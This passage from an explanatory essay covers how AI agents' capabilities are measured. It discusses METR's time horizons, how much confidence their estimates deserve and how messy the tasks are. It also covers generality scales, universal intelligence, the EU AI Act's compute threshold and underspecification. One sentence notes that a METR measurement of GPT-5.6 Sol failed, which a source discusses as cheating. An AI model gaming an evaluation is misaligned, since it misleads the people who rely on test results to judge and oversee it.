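| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

Real agents can be closer to the right-hand column. METR's March estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, were just under 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The 80% figure is the relevant one for someone who can tolerate one failure in five, but there is no usable figure for someone who can tolerate only one in a hundred. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

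One curve has to fit tasks of every length, so results on very easy tasks affect the estimate for very hard ones. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than the real ones. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve could be steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

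A 50% success rate at a given task length can also combine tasks the agent reliably passes with tasks it reliably fails. METR examined the results of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the variation that the curve models as chance therefore comes from differences between tasks.

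### From two seconds to a working week

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

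Earlier estimates came with very wide confidence intervals. METR calculates these by repeatedly drawing a random sample of task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. METR published the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the one for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

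| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.5 includes the main estimates for both later models. The old suite had too few hard tasks, since only 5 of its 228 took people 16 hours or longer, and METR marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In June 2026, METR couldn't give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a failure that Metavert discusses under the heading of cheating.

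The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. In the original data, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to nearly two hours for its o3. Going from two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes about 14 doublings. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were only six hours, it would take 13, which would hardly change the average pace. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

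Even if time horizons double at a steady rate, some doublings can be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a curve that lets difficulty rise at different rates for different task lengths. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

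### What one horizon reveals about breadth

METR's July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* is the source of the much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight. It combined published scores from nine benchmarks with measured or estimated human times. The figures describe models of that period, but the differences between domains are still instructive.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
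|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition maths and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | calculated by a different method | about 20 months |

Some of these estimates are rough. Where a benchmark had only an overall published score, the researchers couldn't fit a slope, so they used the average slope from METR's own suite. They warn that this can produce large errors, particularly when the horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

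The short horizons for computer use may have little to do with planning. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two benchmarks in that row, found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. An agent that keeps missing the "Save" button will fail both short and long tasks, however good its plan. METR adds that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena, the other benchmark, where agents could read the underlying structure of web pages.

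Video was the domain where the method failed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below half only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. But this wouldn't show that the model could do 17 hours of connected work. If a question requires comparing two scenes, making the film three times as long doesn't add more scenes to compare. People can also skip ahead, so a video's length is a poor measure of the time they would need.

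Video length may have been a poor proxy for difficulty because most of the footage was irrelevant to the questions. METR tested this by running a smaller OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter for the answer. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the pay for a job also had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR therefore calculates a horizon only where human time predicts difficulty reasonably well, and leaves out benchmarks on which most models' success rates fall too little as human time increases.

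A single horizon is therefore very little help in judging the breadth of a model's capabilities. It summarises performance on one mixture of tasks, and a model can raise it by getting much better at one kind without improving at the rest. For Opus 4.6, METR's 50% estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes with all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes without those METR had made public. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems in which the agent has to make a program perform as well as possible, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this kind of work. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

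Reporting a separate time horizon for each domain would show more about an agent's breadth than a single horizon does. An agent with similar horizons in accounting, plumbing advice and contract law is broader than one that manages long tasks only in accounting. The domains tested would still have to be a fair sample, and METR's nine benchmarks barely test the skills needed in management or nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

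### One long task or many short ones

METR's rule that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task separates the length of a task from the volume of work. Searching ten million words for one sentence is also a short task by this rule, because a hundred people could split the text between them. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A hundred programmers couldn't finish it in a hundredth of the time. The METR author quoted above calls this kind of length "serial human labor", meaning work that has to happen in sequence.

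This rule is close to Chan and colleagues' condition that decisions should depend on one another. An agent that finishes a METR task that takes people 12 hours has made a long series of decisions, each relying on earlier ones. Task length is therefore a reasonable proxy for that half of their definition. METR's figure does not directly measure the other half, which is how far ahead an agent can predict.

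Without the rule, a large amount of work could easily be mistaken for difficult work. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of solving each one-hour maths problem. If a test required a thousand correct answers in a row, the agent would pass about once in 23,000 tries (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043). Its horizon would appear to be well under a thousand hours, even though no problem was harder than the others and the agent never had to plan.

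Small failures also add up within a connected task. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if longer tasks involve more steps, each with some chance of failure, the success rate should follow an exponential curve rather than the logistic one METR uses. The chance of success would then be (1/2)^(t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon, and an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. The estimated 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was a little over one hour, and the most favourable of METR's alternative curves would double it, which is still below 3.9 hours. Opus 4.6 therefore failed more of the shorter tasks than a constant risk per hour would predict. This fits the GPT-5 results, in which the kind of task often determined the outcome.

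### Few long tasks, tidy tasks and newcomers

Critics of the time horizon mostly accept how it is calculated but question the tasks used. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none of those lasting two to four, and its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The longer group had only about six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

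The same post argues that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves, including a crude straight line, give the same trend. The employee explained that METR's tasks are spread evenly across the logarithm of their length, models' raw scores rise at a steady rate, and models find longer tasks consistently harder. This answers the objection to the curve but leaves open whether doubling the horizon means much. Another commenter illustrated that concern with raw scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. The horizon roughly tripled from o3 to Opus 4.5, while the raw score rose by nine percentage points.

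METR agrees that it had too few long tasks, and it has added more twice. Its January version (METR, 2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the other 26. When METR compared such estimates with actual human times, 80% were within a factor of four, so a task labelled "16 hours" might take four. The longest labels are particularly likely to be too high, since a task often ranks among the longest partly because its length was overestimated. One rough correction would lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, although METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

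The people who provided the baselines were skilled but new to the problem. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who has to find out how everything works before starting. Somebody who had maintained the same program for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The comparison is fair, as METR argues, because the agents start from the same position. But it means, as METR also says, that an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to a day's work by an experienced employee.

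The tidiness of the tasks is a more serious problem, because it affects which abilities they test. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Much ordinary work involves other people, unclear instructions and results that somebody has to judge. Maria's trip to Lyon would be a tidy task if the trains and hotels didn't change while the assistant worked, and a messy one if the hotel cancelled and her manager wanted to change the dates. Kwa and colleagues had people rate their tasks for "messiness", and the agents did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

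Messiness ratings give some idea of how far results on tidy tasks might carry over to ordinary work, but they bring judgement into a method that otherwise relies on measured times and pass marks, and two raters may disagree about how messy a task is. Researchers also cannot correct a time horizon for messiness with much confidence unless the test suite contains tasks about as messy as the work in question.

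The November update partly fills this gap. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, although models of the same generation can finish a week's programming.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is enormous in practice. Naam converted models' scores on a general index of benchmarks into METR-style horizons and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion adds uncertainty because METR didn't measure these horizons directly, and impossible requests may have lowered the companies' figures.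 Naam discusses both objections. Neither seems likely to account for a factor of 30 by itself, but METR's results for computer use show that differences of that size can occur between domains without anyone having made a mistake.

Studies in this field often provide weak evidence about performance outside the test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might make AI systems hard to control, including agency, which they divide up as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do. They gave none of the studies their top mark for external validity, the degree to which findings hold in other settings.

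### Ten years of watering and ten minutes of planting

Even with a perfect suite of tasks, the time horizon wouldn't measure temporal reach. For example, three agents might work in the same orchard. Two are versions of the irrigation agent, one told only to keep the soil moist each day and the other to keep the trees bearing until the tenth harvest. The third runs only once, before any trees are planted, and chooses which varieties to plant so that the orchard will still be productive in thirty years.

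| Agent | Time a person would need | Run time | Temporal reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the soil moist each day | 5 minutes a day | 10 years | until the evening |
| Keeps the trees bearing until the tenth harvest | 5 minutes a day | 10 years | up to 10 years |
| Chooses the trees | 1 day | 10 minutes | 30 years |

The two watering agents differ only in temporal reach. The planting agent has by far the shortest run time and the longest reach. Ranking the agents by how long they work, which Anthropic measured for Claude Code, would put the planting agent last. Ranking them by task length would put it first, but only because choosing trees happens to take a person longer than watering them. If a gardener could choose from a list of three varieties in two minutes, the planting agent would rank last by task length too, even though its goal would still span thirty years.

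METR's kind of test can't easily include such goals. A program has to score each attempt, so success has to be visible by the time the run ends or very soon afterwards, and the planting agent's result wouldn't be known for thirty years. A tester could use a simulated orchard or ask an expert to judge the choice, but would then be scoring a prediction about the harvest.

Longer horizons won't solve this problem. The METR author is wary of speculating about horizons of months or years, partly because it isn't clear what they would mean. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR's suite had no tasks with repeated human interaction that could show which is right. In the first case, the manager could hold the long-term goal and give the agent a new short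 one each week, so each of the agent's goals would last a week even though the project took three years.

The two watering agents would also behave identically for most of the year. In a dry spring, the agent with the ten-year goal might close the valves to encourage deeper roots, while the other would keep them open. But closed valves would be weak evidence of the ten-year goal, since a faulty sensor or a forecast of rain could also explain them. To tell the agents apart, someone would have to set up cases in which the best action for today's moisture differs from the best action for the tenth harvest, and rule out other explanations. Tests of whether an agent sticks to its goal under pressure similarly give it a reason to do something else.

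## Generality: counting the tasks and domains an agent can handle

A long time horizon is weak evidence of generality, or capability breadth, which is the range of work an agent can do. Scoring generality requires deciding which tasks count, how well an agent must do them and how much each one matters. Different decisions can make the same agent look broad or narrow.

### Narrow and general systems

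Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Performance is a separate dimension, measured against people.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow system at this level |
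|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold |

This scale has only two values for generality, narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is narrow however well it performs. ChatGPT was general as of September 2023, but only at the Emerging level. A system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, and although ChatGPT could write a short essay as well as a typical skilled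 adult, it was much weaker at maths and factual accuracy.

Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks make up the range, what share of them a general system must master, or whether some tasks should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people count as generally intelligent despite their gaps. Nobody can list every task a general system might do, so they recommend a benchmark that testers keep adding to. A tester can show that a system falls short by finding a task that people can typically do but the system can't. Showing that a system is general is harder, because the result depends on how long and how inventively testers have looked for such tasks.

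*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, gives the performance levels only partial marks for measurability because the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail.

### From one game to every domain

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classifying agents as simply narrow or general. They argue that people need to know how general an agent is to forecast its impact. Under the two-way split, a chess program and a self-driving car are both narrow, although driving involves many more tasks than chess. They therefore propose six levels of generality and place four systems on them.

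| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | Perform no task in any domain | |
| G.1 | Master one task, without transferring the skill even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
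| G.4 | Work successfully in most domains of human thought | |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | |

G.3 is a very wide level, covering agents that handle anywhere from two or three domains up to half of all human cognitive domains. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this level, even though Claude could also operate a browser and call other software.

The scale also doesn't set how well an agent must perform a task. ChatGPT-3.5 reached G.3 because it could complete groups of tasks such as finding information, giving advice and translating. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at the Emerging level for most tasks, so a rater who took "successfully" to mean "at least as well as a typical skilled adult" might have rated it lower.

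It's also unclear what a rater should count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define generality as the ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts, cognitive tasks or economically valuable tasks. An agent that handles a shop's complaints by phone, email and chat works in three contexts but has one role.

Their discussion of generality also includes properties that have little to do with the breadth of tasks an agent can handle. They write that mid-range generality appears when agents can plan and carry out goals "over multiple iterations". The irrigation agent does this for ten years without learning any task outside its orchard. The office assistant stops after ten minutes but handles far more kinds of work.

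Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that more general agents can set their own objectives and pursue them across domains. Setting objectives concerns where an agent's goals come from, which they already count at GC.5, the top level of goal complexity. A rater who followed their discussion could therefore count one ability twice. Their table of levels doesn't mention iterations or self-set objectives, so a rater who used only the table would measure breadth of capability more cleanly.

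### An average over every possible environment

Another approach averages an agent's performance over every environment it could possibly face, instead of listing domains. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In chess, the actions are moves and a win could bring a reward of 1.

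Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
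- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The set of environments, E, is infinite, so the environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. One environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts as much as 1,024 environments with a complexity of 20 bits.

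Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that tries actions at random and records which ones earn reward would score higher, as it should on a measure of breadth, because it would find some useful pattern in almost every environment.

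Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. There is no general method for finding K (see the discussion of goal complexity), which Legg and Hutter call the main drawback of their definition. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and a single environment may keep giving rewards forever. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original definition as theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

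Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with Levin's Kt, a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Kt is computable because a search can stop running any program once it has taken too long to beat the best one found so far.

A computable version would still depend heavily on the weights. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the very high weight that the formula gives to the simplest problems. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so the choice of language implicitly affects which environments count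 most.

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, also includes a kind of time horizon. They describe a playground where an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a tiny reward, or climb up for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom. Legg and Hutter decided against a fixed limit on how far ahead rewards count, because for any limit, some task requires looking further. Υ therefore rises both when an agent handles more environments and when it plans further ahead, and the total doesn't show which has happened.

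### Separating generality from capability

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues propose a measure of generality that researchers can calculate from ordinary test results. They use the difficulty of each task to give every agent two scores. Capability reflects how far up the difficulty scale the agent's successes extend. Generality reflects how reliably it solves the easier tasks before failing at harder ones.

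Let ψ(h) be the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty h, from 0 to 1. The measures are

Capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Generality Γ = 1/S.

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the agent's success curve. M is larger when the agent's successes are among the harder tasks. If an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, 2M equals Ψ², the spread is zero, and generality is infinite. The spread increases as the agent fails more of the easy tasks while solving harder ones.

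Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and three agents have the same capability.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves everything harder than 5 and nothing easier | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The second agent could be a specialist that knows half of the subjects perfectly and nothing about the rest. Its low generality shows this gap without anyone having to sort the tasks by subject.

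Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to a test in which 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. The researchers measured difficulty with Levin's Kt. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability, since they solved some hard series of that kind, but they were less general than most of the people because they missed easy series with other patterns.

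This measure of generality describes the pattern of an agent's successes and failures, not how many tasks it can do, so it has to be read together with capability. A toy that does every trivial task and nothing else gets infinite generality. An agent that solves 10% of tasks at every difficulty has the same spread as one that solves 90%, since both come to 10 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 3.

The scores also depend on how difficulty is measured. When the researchers compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty, and a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, was the most general under another. Scoring an office agent would require rating tasks as different as answering an awkward email and fixing a faulty spreadsheet on the same scale. One option is to use the time a skilled person needs, but METR's results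 by domain show that this predicts difficulty much better for some kinds of work than for others.

### Twelve fields or six thousand tasks

Even with a good difficulty scale, the mix of test tasks affects the result. If 90% of the tasks are about accounting, an agent that knows only accounting will look general.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show how grouping questions into tasks can mislead judgments of generality. They compare two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks of four questions each. The first looks more general because it scores something on every task, while the second fails two completely. But sorting the 24 questions into four subjects shows that the first agent fails every question in one subject. The second agent answers the easy questions consistently and does much worse on the hard ones.

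The effect can be much larger when someone tries to cover all human work. Suppose a researcher divides work into 12 fields, such as finance, law and construction, with 10 jobs in each field and 50 tasks in each job, for a total of 6,000 tasks. In ten of the fields, the office assistant can do 30 of the 50 tasks in each of two jobs, such as bookkeeping and payroll in finance. It can't do any of the tasks in the other eight jobs in those fields, or any in construction or farming.

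| Unit counted | The assistant can do at least one task in it | The assistant can do at least half the tasks in it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 fields | 10 (83%) | 0 (0%) |
| 120 jobs | 20 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
| 6,000 tasks | 600 (10%) | 600 (10%) |

The same assistant covers 83% of work, 10% or none of it, depending on how the work is counted. A rater who counts fields by the looser rule could put it at G.4, since it works in most domains, while one who counts tasks would call it narrow. People also differ in how they divide work into tasks, so counting tasks is not necessarily more objective, even though tasks are smaller than fields. O*NET, a large database of occupations, defines a task as "the smallest unit of activity with a meaningful outcome", according to *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. Answering a complaint might be one such unit or three: finding the order, deciding on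 a refund and writing the reply.

A stricter threshold would reduce the count. Suppose the assistant succeeds at least half the time on its 600 tasks, but at least 95% of the time on only 150 of them. At a 95% threshold, it covers 2.5% of tasks. If the 150 are spread evenly over the 20 jobs, the assistant no longer handles half the tasks in any job.

A threshold based on human performance also depends on which people the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against people who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An agent that knows 200 words of Hungarian would do better in the language than nearly everyone in such a sample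 from Brazil, but worse than nearly everyone who speaks Hungarian.

Weighting tasks differently can change an agent's measured generality as much as counting them differently. If the assistant's 600 tasks include email, forms and scheduling, they might take up 40% of all working hours despite being 10% of the tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* recommends that benchmark tasks occur in the same proportions as in real work, which favours weighting by time or frequency. It also notes that decisions requiring discretion take up only a small part of a public servant's time. An agent that did all of a benefits office's paperwork but couldn't decide claims would cover most of the hours without doing the work that matters most to claimants.

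None of these weights is correct for every purpose. Weighting tasks by hours suits an employer who wants to know how much labour an agent could save. A safety assessor may care more about a few dangerous abilities, which would hardly affect a total based on hours.

### Merged benchmarks and paid projects

Researchers who measure today's models often combine existing benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale using results from 41 of them. Few models have taken all the tests, so the method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates how difficult each benchmark is from the models that several benchmarks have in common. It then assumes that

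expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model gets a higher index for doing well on harder benchmarks.

Every model has one value of C for all subjects, so the index measures an average level of ability. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at law could have the same index as one that is fairly good at both. Using many benchmarks makes the average depend less on any one subject, but the index still doesn't show how many subjects a model has mastered.

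People and models can also have opposite strengths. As *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) notes, most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale can't represent both patterns, so the post estimates four abilities for each model and each group of people: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and performance on older question-answering tests.

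It estimates that by late August 2026, leading models were ahead of every group of people in scientific knowledge and were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work. In abstract reasoning, they had probably passed the average person but were behind experts.

Four scores describe range better than one, but the data barely support four. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a result, and the average test-taker had results on about six benchmarks. The calculation produced consistent axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. A profile covering dozens of domains would need far more testing.

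The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of the benchmarks that define the agentic axis. Agents attempt freelance projects that people have paid for, and the score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at that time scored 2.5%.

The projects are varied and the standard is demanding, so a large rise in the score would be strong evidence that agents can do more paid work. But the headline score is an average. If the projects came equally from ten trades, an agent that completed every project in four trades and none in the other six would score 40%, as would one that completed 40% in every trade. The first agent could replace freelancers in four trades, while the second agent's work would need checking in all ten. Separate results for each trade would distinguish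 the two.

### Profiles of separate abilities

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose reporting ten abilities separately: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each ability, testers would give the same tasks to a system and a large sample of people, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

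The resulting profile measures range, at least across these ten abilities. If a system scored at the 99th percentile in nine of them and the 10th in social cognition, the profile would show the weakness, but an average of about 90 would hide it. Burnell and colleagues expect that a serious weakness in even one ability would leave a system unable to do some tasks that most people can do. Their published profiles so far describe imaginary systems, because existing benchmarks leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

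*A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, also divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score. The ten separate scores show a system's range, but the total is an average, so strength in mathematics can make up for weakness in memory. Burnell and colleagues cite this work and argue that existing efforts don't cover all of human cognition or include robust comparisons with people.

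*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers a more detailed profile. It rates each test question by how much it demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge, on scales that start at 0. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time, provided the question's other demands are lower. This is much like METR's 50% time horizon, with level of demand in place of task length. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

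Researchers can turn a profile into a single level by setting a minimum for every ability instead of averaging. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes an agent's worst result within each family of tests and awards a level only if the agent passes the threshold in every family. An agent that scores 95, 95 and 20 has the same average as one that scores 70 three times, but only the second would pass a minimum of 50. This method rewards range much more directly than averaging does. However, one faulty test can lower an agent's level, and someone still has to choose the families.

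Abilities are also different from domains of work. An agent might match most people in memory, reasoning and planning but never have encountered the software a hospital uses to book operations. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing a system on the actual work before deploying it. They also recommend including a system's built-in tools in the tests, though they acknowledge that this makes the same model appear more intelligent with a calculator than without one.

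### A legal threshold based on computing power

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines offered an indicative criterion with two parts. Training the model had to take more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the model had to be able to generate language as text or speech, or images or video from text. A company can check both parts without testing what its model can do.

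The first part uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for generality. The Commission chose a threshold that roughly corresponds to training a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the text, so a model with a billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments, and one with ten billion after 1.7 trillion. The calculation is the same whether the text covers many subjects or only chess.

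The second part excludes some, but not all, narrow systems that take a lot of computation to train. It excludes a program that only plays chess, for example, but a speech transcription model generates text and could take more than 10²³ operations to train. The guidelines treat such a model as an exception because it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. They also allow for a model that falls below the threshold but is unusually general. In doubtful cases, somebody therefore still has to judge how wide a model's range of tasks is, and faces the same difficulties about what to count.

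A fixed threshold of computing power also becomes a less reliable sign of breadth as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency has risen even faster than earlier studies suggested, so developers can reach a given level of ability with less and less computation. More general models could then fall below the threshold.

The threshold is also limited for agents because it applies to the computation used to train a model. A developer can widen the range of tasks an agent handles by connecting the same model to a browser, a payment system and a company's files, without adding to that computation.

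## Underspecification: how much is left for the agent to decide

A person who asks an agent for a literature review on coral reefs lets it choose the search terms, the papers and the order of the argument. Chan and colleagues call this underspecification, and define it as the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal set by its operators or designers without being told concretely how. In their literature-review example, a user who names only the topic might not even be able to specify which papers are relevant, so the user can also lose control over the decisions left to the agent.

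Underspecification is defined by what a system can do, although the name describes an instruction. The same short prompt may get a good review from one agent and a useless one from another. Reading the prompt is enough to see how much it leaves open, but the agents have to be tested to find out how well each one handles it.

### Unstated methods, vague goals and undecided training

An instruction can make the goal clear without specifying the method. "Book Maria on the 9:14 train to Lyon" doesn't name a website or a way to pay, but everyone would agree on whether the agent had done it.

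An instruction can leave the goal vague. Staufer and colleagues use the example "make money", which gives no amount, deadline or acceptable level of risk. Selling an old printer and borrowing heavily to buy shares would both fit this instruction, though the person who gave it might strongly object to the borrowing.

The word also has a third, technical sense, which concerns training. Chan and colleagues cite D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, for their definition, but that paper is about how developers produce a model. A training process is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind that the developers kept back for testing. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a set of equations with too many unknowns to have a single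 solution. Given only that x + y = 10, for example, there is no reason to choose 3 and 7 over 4 and 6.

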